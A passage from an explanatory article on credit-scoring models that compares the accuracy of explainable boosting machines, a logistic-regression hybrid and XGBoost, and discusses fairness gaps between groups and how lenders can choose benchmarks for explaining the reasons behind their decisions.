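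A gap of that size matters to a lender, but it is between XGBoost and one of the simplest readable models. Explainable boosting machines, which give each input its own curve, can capture much more. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes their accuracy as comparable to XGBoost's. In a large test on heart disease, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found an AUC of 0.8430 for both an explainable boosting machine and XGBoost, and 0.8432 for a neural network. This result shows only that the gap can disappear on some data, since credit files may contain stronger interactions between inputs than health surveys do.

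As a compromise, Kanziga and colleagues built a hybrid model that adds a boosted-tree correction to a logistic regression. The hybrid matched XGBoost on the Taiwanese data, with an AUC of 0.776. They call a prediction fully interpretable if, by their measure, at least 90 percent of it comes from the logistic regression. Only 6.3 percent of borrowers in the test data had predictions that met this standard. Those borrowers had a default rate of 69.5 percent, so a lender would want to decline them, although the measure tends to select high-risk borrowers by construction. Where the correction dominates a prediction, the lender still needs SHAP to explain the correction.

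The hybrid may also be unfair, by giving some groups less reliable reasons than others. On East African survey data, rural respondents were 18 percentage points more likely than urban ones to get a prediction that relied heavily on the correction, and people with little schooling were 32 points more likely than people with more. The model predicted who had a bank account, not who would default, but a lender using such a hybrid should check for similar gaps between groups.

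Each lender can measure the accuracy gap between a readable model and a more complex one on its own data. FinRegLab reports that banks generally propose a more complex model only if it predicts better than a simpler one, though they differ on how much better it must be, and some require a traditional model as a benchmark. If the best readable model is nearly as accurate, its easier and more stable explanations are a good reason to choose it. If the gap is several points, calculating the reasons exactly on a constrained tree model may be the better compromise.

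A lender with a readable model must still choose a benchmark. For the scorecard applicant in the earlier example, each of three benchmarks gave a different leading reason. Retraining can also shift weight between overlapping inputs in a logistic regression, as in a more complex model. A lender with a scorecard can skip the 20 reruns, but it still needs to write a reference policy and compare the reasons before and after each update.
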